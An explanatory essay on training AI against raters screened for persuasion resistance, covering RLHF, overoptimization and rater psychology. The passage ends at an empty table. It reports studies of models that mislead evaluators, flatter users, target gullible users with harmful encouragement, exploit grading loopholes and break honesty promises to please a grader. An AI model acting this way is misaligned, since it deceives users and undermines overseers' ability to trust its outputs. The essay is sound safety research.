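# Training AI Against Raters Chosen for Resistance to Persuasion

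## Human approval as a training signal, and the idea of screening the raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it, along with other methods, to turn a model that can only continue a piece of text into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. RLHF doesn't require anyone to write down what makes an answer good, because the people who judge the outputs, called raters, only have to recognize a good answer.

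RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, and raters sometimes approve of wrong answers, especially ones supported by a convincing argument. One possible remedy is to test many people with misleading arguments, keep those who are hardest to persuade, and train only on their judgments. This might solve the problem or only shift it elsewhere, depending on how training uses the raters' approval.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

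The standard procedure starts with comparisons. A rater sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer collects many thousands of such choices. The developer then fits a reward model to them. This is a separate model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a number, so that a computer can score new outputs without asking a person. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, the scores r relate to the raters' choices like this:

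$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores split the raters evenly. An output two points ahead should win about 88% of the time.

In the last step the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, minus a penalty for straying from the model it started as. Formally, training looks for the model π that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(y)] - \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

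where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in nats (a unit of information) of how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. Developers include the penalty because a reward model's scores mean less for outputs unlike those the raters saw. A small λ lets training push harder. A cruder method, best-of-n, skips this training altogether: generate n candidate outputs, score each, and keep the highest. Here optimization pressure grows with n.

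Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to a bias in the ratings. The best solution to the penalized problem multiplies each output's original probability by a weight, $e^{r/\lambda}$, and rescales. Let g equal 1 for outputs with some trait and 0 for the rest. The frequency of the trait then changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(g,\, e^{r/\lambda})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\lambda}]}$$

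with both quantities computed under the starting model. So the trait becomes more common exactly when it goes along with high weights. Their example is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's belief when the belief is false. If raters lean toward answers that agree with the user, the reward model will tend to score agreement highly, and optimization will produce more of it. The size of the effect also depends on the starting model, since one that almost never endorses false beliefs offers little to amplify.

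In this analysis, optimization amplifies a bias in the reward but cannot create one. The bias comes from the people who made the comparisons. Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward with a penalty on agreement. Changing who makes the comparisons would also address the same cause.

### Goodhart's law and the rise-then-fall curve

A reward model's score is a proxy, so training can raise the score without improving the quality that developers want. The economist Charles Goodhart had earlier described the same problem in British monetary policy, observing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Lambert's textbook chapter on RLHF, *Over Optimization*, pairs this observation with the popular version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Lambert also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting.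 An overfitted model does badly on new examples of its task, whereas an overoptimized one keeps doing well at a task that was slightly wrong from the start.

Researchers had often seen this happen with reward models before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much for the purpose, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized against the smaller models' scores while tracking the gold score.

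The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, leveled off and fell. For best-of-n it followed a simple curve,

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D}$$

in which α reflects how much of the early gain is real and β how quickly the proxy's errors take over. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Best-of-n has a known divergence, ln n − (n−1)/n, so choosing among 1,000 candidates costs about 6 nats and choosing among 60,000 about 10. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve on data up to 1,000 candidates and then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

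Overoptimization is the stretch past the peak, where the proxy still rises while quality falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons made it milder. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. The divergence penalty was of limited use because it acted like stopping early on the same curve, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be sensitive to training settings.

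The experiment used models of the GPT-3 generation, so its particular coefficients are out of date. Its design has a more lasting limitation. A model took the place of human raters and its verdicts were correct by definition, so the experiment could only measure how far a reward model departs from its raters. Gao and colleagues note that they did not capture the mismatch between the labels raters give and what they intend. Persuasion does its harm through that mismatch, and even a perfect reward model would reproduce every mistake that a persuasive answer can lead raters to make.

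### How far approval can drift from quality

There is good reason to worry about such mistakes now. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On UK policy questions, the AI systems moved people 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them in advance and stood to win cash prizes. Among people who began opposed to the assigned position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, against 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. The advantage seems to come from the quantity of information the AI provides, since AI limited to human message lengths and typing speeds only tied with the debaters once they had been coached.

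In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions with right answers, which policy questions rarely have. When participants got no feedback on whether their answers were correct, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Raters who judge hard outputs often lack such feedback too.

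None of this shows that ordinary RLHF teaches a model to mislead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested that with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of that task and a general one trained on public preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, which resembled how their evaluators checked code.

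The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. In the table, false approval is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, on items the model got wrong both before and after training.

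| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved. False approval rose by 24.1 points on questions with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programs. The trained models invented statistics more convincingly, kept their arguments for wrong answers consistent, and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two question settings and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators cannot explain the result. But Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable evaluators, the comparison most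 relevant to screening.

Later work has undercut much of this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the training process had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward models never saw the passages. A model trained this way can only learn to sound right. When they re-ran the setting with the general reward, using the full passages and a newer model that could fit them, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared. The pattern also disappeared when they kept the newer model and put the truncation back, although accuracy then stayed near chance, so the missing text was not the only cause. They re-ran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

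The 2024 percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a well-built pipeline does. Even so, experienced evaluators who were paid to be accurate accepted more wrong answers from a model whose reward had no access to the facts. Raters of very capable systems may end up much like that reward model, able to judge how an argument sounds but unable to check it. Other studies raise similar concerns without depending on Wen's setup. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives evidence from two small Llama models that RLHF shifts outputs toward indifference to truth. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoring agreement were common and changed behavior in every configuration they tried.

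Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they accept that products trained on user feedback have shown the problem. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

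Before the release, a small group of users tried OpenAI's update and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, although they did not specifically flag sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI sided with the users and later called this "the wrong call". The two groups had given opposite advice about the same model, and the choice between them mattered a great deal. But the episode does not test screening, because the testers were experienced model designers whom nobody had picked for resisting persuasion, and they reviewed a finished model instead of supplying its training signal.

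Even a few susceptible people can be enough to cause harm. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In a therapy-like setting, only users described as gullible or overdependent would reward the model for encouraging harmful behavior. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognize them from cues in the conversation and encouraged harmful behavior with them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Real people may give fainter cues, but the result is still the clearest reason to keep easily swayed people out of the training signal, because their approval can reinforce behavior that other users never see.

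### Choosing the raters

The idea of selecting judges predates these experiments. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) discussed debate, a training scheme in which two AI systems argue over a question and a human judge picks the winner. They suspected that debate would extend the reasoning of strong judges and worsen the biases of weak ones. They suggested that researchers might be able to find, train or assemble "superjudges", similar to the "superforecasters" in Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, amateurs who for years predicted world events better than many professionals.

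Irving and Askell suggested identifying good judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time to think, or known experts. They cautioned that "it is not obvious a priori that good filters exist" and that a filter could introduce its own bias. Skill at judging one subject might also not carry over to another, which would be a serious problem on questions where nobody can check the answer.

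The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has taken up the question in its current research agenda. In *Cognitive Science*, the institute credits Irving and Askell and asks whether training would improve if developers weighted judgments by the raters' confidence and gave less weight to poorly calibrated raters, whose confidence is a poor match for their accuracy. It also asks whether raters do better when developers pool their judgments, let them talk to each other first, or give them more time. Screening is an extreme form of weighting in which some raters get full weight and the rest get none. Resistance to persuasion is a different criterion from calibration or agreement with experts, so a developer would need a separate test for it.

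A test for screening raters could follow the format that Jones and colleagues used to study trust. Their participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In one condition, the advisor was an AI that argued for the wrong answer in the first four conversations. A developer could give N people a version in which the advisor always argues for the wrong answer, and record how far each person's confidence moved toward that answer and how often they changed their answer. The J people who moved least would form the screened pool and supply M comparisons. The developer would train the reward model on those comparisons alone and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

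A stricter test leaves fewer people to do the same work, so each must make more judgments. Suppose N is 1,000 and the developer keeps the most resistant tenth, so J is 100. Matching the 90,000 training comparisons in Gao and colleagues' main experiments would take 900 judgments from each person. Their reward models barely beat chance when trained on fewer than 2,000 comparisons, and even 2,000 would take 20 judgments from each.

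The objection to screening raters is that their approval is still a proxy. When a developer trains a model on the judgments of people who are hard to persuade, optimization favors whatever wins their approval, including any misleading technique that works on skeptics. With enough optimization pressure, the model learns to mislead skeptical people, whereas training with unscreened raters would have produced a model that misleads ordinary people.

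## What a test of persuasion resistance selects

A rater can resist a misleading argument by noticing what is wrong with it, or simply by being slow to agree with anything. Discerning raters will still approve good outputs, while stubborn ones will reject them along with the bad. The screening test outlined above doesn't distinguish between these raters, because the advisor always argues for the wrong answer and so never gives them a good reason to change their minds.

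### Discernment and stubbornness

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise, gives each trait its own number. Imagine that every output makes an impression on the rater, and that good outputs make better impressions on average, with some overlap. The rater approves whenever the impression passes a certain threshold. Let H be the share of good outputs that the rater approves, and F the share of bad ones. If the impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread, then

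$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The sensitivity, d′, measures discernment as the distance, in standard deviations, between a rater's average impression of a good output and that of a bad one. The criterion, c, is the position of the rater's threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A rater with a high criterion approves few outputs, whether good or bad.

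The table compares two invented raters, A and B, and a version of A with the same ability to judge quality but a stricter threshold. The last two columns assume equal numbers of good and bad outputs, and pairs of one good and one bad output.

| Rater | Good outputs approved | Bad outputs approved | d′ | c | Approvals that are right | Picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 | 75% | 90% |
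| B | 20% | 10% | 0.44 | 1.06 | 67% | 62% |
| A, stricter | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 | 88% | 90% |

A test that counts only how often raters are fooled selects B over A, because B approves a third as many bad outputs. But A's approvals are right more often. B avoids bad outputs mainly by rejecting nearly everything, including four in five good outputs. If the developer wants fewer false approvals, asking A to be stricter works much better than hiring B, because A then approves no more bad outputs than B does and still approves 70% of the good ones.

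The formulas show why the test makes this mistake. Rearranging them gives

$$-z(F) = c + \frac{d'}{2}$$

so a score based only on false approvals adds the criterion to half the sensitivity. Suppose that the two vary independently from person to person, with equal spread. The most resistant tenth of people would then stand about 1.6 standard deviations above average in criterion and only 0.8 in sensitivity. Screening would improve the pool's discernment, but it would raise its stubbornness twice as much. The true proportions depend on how much people differ in each trait, which a test made up entirely of misleading arguments cannot reveal.

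Stubbornness helps even less in standard RLHF, where raters say which of two outputs is better, because that choice involves no threshold for approval. A rater who picks whichever output makes the better impression will be right with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That is 90% for A and 62% for B, so B would supply nearly four times as many wrong labels. A high criterion offers some protection only where raters judge one output at a time, as users do with a thumbs-up button.

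A developer could fix the test by having the advisor argue for the right answer in half of the conversations, with people who started with the wrong one. The share of these people who change their minds is H, the share who give in to misleading arguments is F, and the developer can rank everyone by d′. This would make the test about twice as long.

### Who resisted in the experiments

Jones and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on who resists AI persuasion. Across four experiments, they recorded 3,563 conversations in which a persuader argued for an assigned answer to a reasoning question, whether or not it was true. The AI persuaders (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, GPT-5 in the fourth) had explicit permission to lie. The fourth experiment also used human persuaders. The first three experiments recruited 671 undergraduates at one American university, and the fourth recruited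 263 adults from an online panel.

The researchers varied how often the advisor was right in the first four of the five conversations and whether participants then learned the correct answer. In the third experiment, some participants got a one-line message naming an answer instead of a conversation. In the fifth conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. In the first two experiments, the disagreement was about a question the participant had felt unsure about. In the third, it was about the correct answer they had felt surest of, and in the fourth, a confident answer that could be right or wrong.

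After the conversations, participants in the first three experiments filled in a 30-item questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Modic, Anderson and Palomäki developed it to study why people fall for scams (*We will make you like our research*, 2018). Respondents rate how much they agree with statements about themselves in ten areas, including self-control, attitudes to advertising and the influence of other people's approval.

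The total score did predict persuasion. Persuaders succeeded 3.9 percentage points more often for each standard deviation increase in susceptibility, after adjusting for the participant's initial confidence, whether the persuader's answer was true, and differences between the experiments. The estimates were similar in all three experiments, but only the third experiment was large enough to distinguish the effect from zero on its own.

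Most of this association came from one area, need for cognition, which is the tendency to engage in effortful thinking. People who scored one standard deviation higher on it were persuaded 3.9 points less often, as large a difference as for the whole questionnaire. It was also the only area still significantly linked with persuasion after a correction for testing ten areas at once, and only for changes in confidence. For changes of answer, it narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.054). Jones and colleagues suggest that people had to work through fluent, information-dense arguments to resist them, and that those who dislike such effort may not have tried.

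If that is right, need for cognition reflects discernment, which is what a developer wants. But the 3.9 points don't establish this, because they average persuasion toward true answers with persuasion toward false ones. People who enjoy thinking may be better at spotting bad arguments, or just better at defending whatever they already believe. Testing whether the association is stronger for false answers than for true ones would help separate these explanations. A smaller concern is that participants described themselves after the conversations, and someone who had just changed several answers might have been less inclined to say they enjoy hard thinking.

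Participants who rated themselves as more experienced in physics, logic or probability answered more questions on those subjects correctly and with more confidence, but they were no harder to persuade. In probability, they were persuaded slightly more often. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the results are weak evidence about professionals, but they are still a reason not to use a résumé in place of a test of resistance.

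In all four experiments, the more confident people were in an answer, the harder it was to persuade them to change it. But 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Jones and colleagues had chosen questions that people tend to get wrong, so the figure would be lower for everyday questions. Raters of advanced AI systems will also face questions on which intuition misleads, though, and a screen that rewards people for keeping their confident answers would admit many whose answers are wrong.

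### What the questionnaire could gain

A developer could use the questionnaire alone to select the least susceptible tenth of people. If scores follow a normal distribution, this group would average about 1.75 standard deviations from the mean. At 3.9 points per standard deviation, persuaders' success rate would be roughly 7 percentage points lower with this group than with the average person.

The starting point depends on the situation. In the conversations that allowed the fairest comparison of true and false claims, AI persuaders arguing for a false answer persuaded 71% of the participants who disagreed with them. The table applies the estimate to that figure, and its last column uses the earlier example of 1,000 people tested and 90,000 comparisons needed.

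| Share kept | Average distance from the mean | Fall in persuasion | Persuaded of false answers | Comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.80 SD | 3 points | 68% | 180 |
| A quarter | 1.27 SD | 5 points | 66% | 360 |
| A tenth | 1.75 SD | 7 points | 64% | 900 |
| A hundredth | 2.67 SD | 10 points | 61% | 9,000 |

Even a very strict screen would leave a pool of raters who give in to most false arguments of this kind. Keeping one person in a hundred instead of one in ten gains only about 4 more points and requires ten times as many judgments from each rater.

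The table is an extrapolation and could be wrong in either direction. Given the uncertainty in the 3.9-point estimate alone, the gain from keeping a tenth could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. The calculation also assumes that the trend holds at the extremes, where there are few participants, and is the same for false answers as for true ones. Applicants for paid rating work, unlike students in an experiment, would also have a job to gain by presenting themselves as careful thinkers.

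The choice of questions seems to have mattered far more than the choice of people. Jones and colleagues report that persuaders succeeded in 84% of the final conversations in the first two experiments, where participants had been unsure of their answers, and in 42% in the third, where participants had been sure and right. The experiments differed in other ways too, so confidence may not explain the whole 42-point gap. Still, the gap is six times the reduction that screening out nine-tenths of the applicants would achieve. A developer might gain more by sending each rater the questions that person knows how to answer, if it can identify those questions.

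### Noise in a behavioral test

A behavioral test, such as the one with the misleading advisor, looks more promising than a questionnaire. But some of the people who give in least will have done well by luck, perhaps because they happened to know the answers or were unusually alert that day. That luck won't last, so the selected group will tend to score worse if tested again, an effect called regression to the mean.

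The size of the effect depends on the test's reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people. If reliability is ρ and the people kept average x standard deviations above the mean on the test, then

$$\text{expected true resistance} = \sqrt{\rho}\; x$$

in standard deviations of true resistance. With a reliability of 0.6, the top tenth's 1.75 becomes about 1.36. Their scores on a second test would fall further, to about ρx, or 1.05 standard deviations of test scores, since a repeat test adds fresh noise. The questionnaire estimate needs no such correction. Its 3.9 points already describe how actual scores, noise included, relate to persuasion.

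Suppose that misleading advisors succeed 71% of the time on average, and that people's long-run rates vary around this with a standard deviation of 15 points. A test of twelve conversations, which takes about an hour, would then have a reliability of roughly 0.6. The tenth of people who were most resistant on the test would give in about 37% of the time during it and about 51% of the time afterwards, so a developer who relied on their test scores would underestimate the pool's susceptibility by 14 points. Selecting them would still reduce susceptibility by 20 points from the average, about three times the improvement from using the questionnaire. The 15-point spread is an assumption, and if people differ less than that, the gain would be smaller and the test less reliable.

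Real tests of this sort may have a reliability below 0.6. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) had 39 healthy adults do the same task twice, two weeks apart. In each of 153 rounds, participants bet on one of two colors after seeing the true odds and a video of an adviser who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. The tendency to follow the advice had a reliability below 0.5, which would shrink the top tenth's 1.75 to 1.24 or less.

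Making the test longer removes only part of the unreliability. Karvelis and colleagues attribute much of it to measurement noise and a little to practice, but a large part remained unexplained and may reflect changes in the participants' state between sessions, which extra rounds on the same day would not average out. The share of rounds in which participants chose the better bet had a reliability of 0.61, the highest of the behavioral measures. This is mildly encouraging for a test of discernment, although with 39 people the measure's lead could be chance.

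People who are unsure of an answer often change it when asked again, even if no one has tried to persuade them. Jones and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that a completely unsure participant would switch half the time and a certain one never would. On the final questions of their first experiment, 79% switched, and they estimated that 40% would have switched anyway. A screening test that ignores such changes will reject people for guessing. Asking some questions twice without a conversation in between would show how often each person's answers change without persuasion.

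### Whether resistance carries over to other topics

Raters have to resist persuasion on whatever the model writes about, but a screening test can cover only a few subjects, so it relies on resistance being a general trait. Some research suggests that it is. *Individual Differences in Attitude Consistency Over Time* presents an 11-item scale on which people rate how stable their attitudes are. Scores were repeatable over five weeks and predicted how stable attitudes on several distinct topics were after a delay. But this stability is closer to stubbornness than to discernment, since a person can hold true and false beliefs equally steadily.

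The susceptibility questionnaire gives less support. People tend to answer its items consistently (internal consistency is about 0.91 out of 1), but this doesn't guarantee that the total score predicts behavior. Modic and colleagues gave a longer version to 6,609 visitors to a BBC website and asked how believable they had found ten kinds of scam. The correlation between scores and believability ratings was only 0.25, so scores accounted for about 6% of the differences between people's ratings.

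The traits that mattered also changed with the setting. Susceptibility to social influence was the strongest predictor of finding scams believable, and need for cognition had less than half as much weight. For reasoning questions, need for cognition was the main predictor and social influence did not stand out. The two studies measured different outcomes in different populations, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that seeing through a fake investment offer and seeing through a false physics argument take somewhat different strengths, so raters chosen for one task might be only average at the other.

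The most obvious shortcuts, selecting people by their distrust of AI or by demographics, also work poorly. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who knew more about AI trusted its competence less but were no less likely to shift their views after talking to it. Participants in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues rated a consistently wrong assistant as unreliable, at 2.5 on a seven-point scale, but still adopted its answer in 61% of final conversations. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that how much advice people took did not depend on their age, across most of adulthood, or on how individualistic their culture was.

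Groups that resist persuasion are hard to identify even in large field studies. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports somewhat larger effects among the platform's heaviest users, but most differences between subgroups were too small to distinguish from chance. This is partly because the overall effect was small, which makes differences in resistance hard to detect. Wen and colleagues' study, where effects were large, also suggests that resistant groups are hard to find, because most evaluators in every condition made more errors after the model's training.

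The missing study would expose the same people to true and false arguments on several subjects, then repeat this weeks later. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset that could answer part of the question. The researchers had 770 Italian adults talk to an AI model once a week for four weeks, measured their need for cognition before each conversation, and asked afterwards how far their opinions had changed. Since each person discussed the same topic every week, the data can show whether resistance lasts but not whether it transfers to other topics. The 770 were also all that remained of the 2,644 people who registered, and people who finish four long conversations may enjoy thinking more than most.

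### From the test to the labels

Even a rater who resists persuasion during the test may judge differently on the job. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) describe how this could affect training. They let an output's score in the Bradley–Terry model depend on the rater's state, which includes mood, attention and strain. The reward model then learns an average of the raters' preferences across those states. If the states vary at random around a normal condition, their effects average out as labels accumulate. But if working conditions push raters in one direction for weeks, the shift remains however many labels the developer collects. For example, they propose that workers who move between reviewing disturbing content and ranking outputs carry the strain of one task into the other.

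The paper offers a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no measurements yet. Such a shift would matter for screening because applicants take the test rested and on their guard, knowing that someone may be trying to fool them. Those who pass then judge many hundreds of comparisons each, with nothing to mark the misleading ones. If resistance depends on willingness to make an effort, as the need-for-cognition result suggests, it is likely to weaken as people tire. A developer could check this by mixing test items with known answers into the regular work, which would measure resistance under the conditions in which raters produce the labels.

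Choosing raters can also change the labels substantially, whether or not it improves them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many annotations don't reflect a settled preference, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion on it. In two existing datasets of human judgments, they looked for annotators who gave inconsistent answers to equivalent questions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

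Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions. Removing annotators who answered at random should have made the averages more precise without moving them so far. The filter selected for consistency, so the numbers do not apply to a screen for persuasion resistance, but they show that the choice of which annotators to keep can determine whether nearly one prompt in five is judged harmful.

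Consistency also does not guarantee good judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues describe an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person's answers would be perfectly repeatable but would not measure what the developer intended. Persuasion resistance has the same weakness, and questions of harm usually have no answer key for checking a changed verdict. A developer who screens raters can see that the labels have changed, but needs a separate set of items with known answers to find out whether they have improved.

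## The argument that the screened pool's approval becomes the new proxy

Suppose a developer overcomes these difficulties and assembles a screened pool whose members judge outputs better than most people do. Their approval is still a proxy, and the argument that training will exploit it has four premises:

1. Even the most resistant raters give some false approvals.
2. Training rewards approval, whatever earned it.
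3. A strong enough search reaches the outputs that win false approval.
4. Some of those outputs win at least as much approval as good ones, or win it more cheaply.

If all four claims are true, training moves the model toward outputs that fool skeptical raters. The first three hold up against the best objections, at least when optimization pressure is high. The fourth is the crux because it can be true or false even of a pool that is very hard to persuade.

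### Whether training finds the raters' mistakes

The claim that every rater makes some mistakes may seem too weak to matter. If three raters each wrongly approve 1% of bad outputs, independently of one another, a majority will approve only about 0.03%. On questions that raters can check for themselves, false approvals might nearly vanish.

But a rater's error rate depends on which bad outputs the rater sees, and training changes those. A screening test can measure the rate only for its own misleading arguments, and not very precisely. A rater who falls for 22% of them in the long run will still pass a twelve-argument test without a failure about one time in twenty. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that models may also make mistakes that no person would make. A test built from familiar tricks won't cover those. Majority voting doesn't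 help with an argument that fools all three raters for the same reason.

A low average rate does not guarantee safety either. The model that Williams and colleagues trained singled out its few gullible users, and this targeting showed little sign of fading even when they made up less than 2% of the population. A model trained on a screened pool might similarly learn which topics or forms of argument the raters judge badly, and exploit those.

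Another objection is that training may reward approval, whatever earned it, without producing a model that pursues approval. If raters mostly approve good outputs, the model may learn good habits and keep them even where a misleading answer would score higher. Some recent results are encouraging. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tested how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

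The rate for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%, so a low rate is far from automatic. A test like this also counts only the exploits its designers can recognize. The low scores suggest that developers can train away cheating they can detect, but by definition they can't detect outputs that fool careful raters.

The argument doesn't require the model to want approval. Training weights an output by $e^{r/\lambda}$, which depends on the output's score $r$ but not on how it earned that score. An undeserved approval therefore strengthens the behavior behind it as much as a deserved one.

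Some models go further and learn to track whoever or whatever scores them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this by changing models' beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores outputs in training. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task, and another copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards honesty. Then they gave both copies a task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

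The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive to the grader during training. The graders were automated, and safety training might have changed the result. But a model with this disposition would have a reason to tailor its writing to skeptics if it knew they were its raters.

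### How far the search has to go

Perhaps the outputs that would fool a skeptic are so unusual that training never reaches them. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, give this objection a mathematical form. Let Z be the set of outputs that the reward scores wrongly, and let $\pi_0(Z)$ be the probability that the starting model produces one of them. They compare training on the flawed reward with training on a correct one, for the same length of time T. The two resulting models will assign any set of outputs probabilities that differ by at most ε, provided that

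$$\pi_0(Z) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where Δ is the largest error in the scores and B is the largest length of the vectors that represent outputs in their simplified model. So if there is some brilliant piece of deception that the starting model would almost never write, the raters' weakness for it hardly matters. This is true even when training uses exact averages over all possible outputs, so the reason isn't just that rare outputs fail to turn up in a sample.

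But the guarantee weakens quickly as training continues. With B = 1, ε = 0.01 and the largest possible scoring error of 2, the guarantee holds at T = 1 only if the flawed outputs start with a probability below about 1 in 2.2 million. At T = 2, the limit is about 1 in 49 billion. Above the limit, the theorem no longer rules out the errors taking over, but they won't necessarily do so.

Best-of-n shows the effect of a longer search more directly. If one output in 10,000 is a wrong answer that the pool would approve, a search through 100 candidates has a 1% chance of including one. The chance rises to 63% with 10,000 candidates and to above 99% with 60,000, the largest number in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

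Most persuasive errors are probably much more common than bizarre outputs that happen to exploit a quirk in the raters. Language models already write fluent, well-organized wrong answers to hard questions, and training can make these more convincing in small steps. The objection is therefore much weaker against ordinary mistakes with good arguments attached than against the bizarre outputs.

### Why the ranking of outputs decides the matter

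A false approval changes the outcome of training only if it helps a bad output beat the good ones. The invented figures below illustrate why this matters, using the share of each pool that approves three kinds of answer to the same question, with two versions of the screened pool.

| Answer | Broad pool | Screened pool | Screened pool, changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering and wrong | 80% | 20% | 20% |
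| Plain and correct | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Rigorous-looking and wrong | 65% | 62% | 50% |

Training on the broad pool favors the flattering answer. Screening nearly eliminates approval for that answer, but the rigorous-looking wrong answer then gets two points more approval than the correct one, so training favors that wrong answer instead. If only 50% of the screened pool approved the rigorous-looking answer, training would favor the correct answer and screening would work.

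The screened pool is the better judge in both versions. If the two wrong answers are counted equally, the broad pool's d′ is about −0.1, so it can't tell right answers from wrong ones here. The screened pool's is about 0.5 in the first version and 0.6 in the second. A developer who measured discernment this way would see a clear improvement in both versions, with little warning that one pool leads training to a wrong answer and the other to the right one.

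Optimization pressure determines how much a two-point lead matters. Suppose the starting model gives each kind of answer a third of the time, and the reward is the share of raters who approve. The next table shows how often the trained model answers correctly as the divergence penalty λ shrinks.

| Training signal | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
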